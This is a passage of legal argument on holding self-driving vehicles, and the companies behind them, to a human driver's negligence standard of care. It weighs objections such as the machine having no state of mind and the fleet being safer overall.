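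There are good practical reasons to hold the computer to that duty and make a company answer for any breach. A court can compare what the vehicle did with what a careful driver would have done, without finding the faulty part of a neural network. The victim of a negligent manoeuvre gets the same protection whether a person or a computer was driving. Courts have also applied the duty to every kind of traffic situation.

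Courts generally judge a driver's care by conduct, so a driver who honestly tried to be careful can still be negligent. By the same test, a computer can be careless even though it has no state of mind. A stronger objection to judging a computer this way is that a human standard demands too little of a machine, but the duty of care, like a reference driver, can serve as a minimum.

Developers would have to pay for individual crashes even if their vehicles were much safer than people overall. They might also object to this, but the law already treats human drivers the same way. A motorist with thirty years of safe driving is still liable for a crash caused by running a stop sign. A company whose vehicles rarely crash would have few claims to pay.
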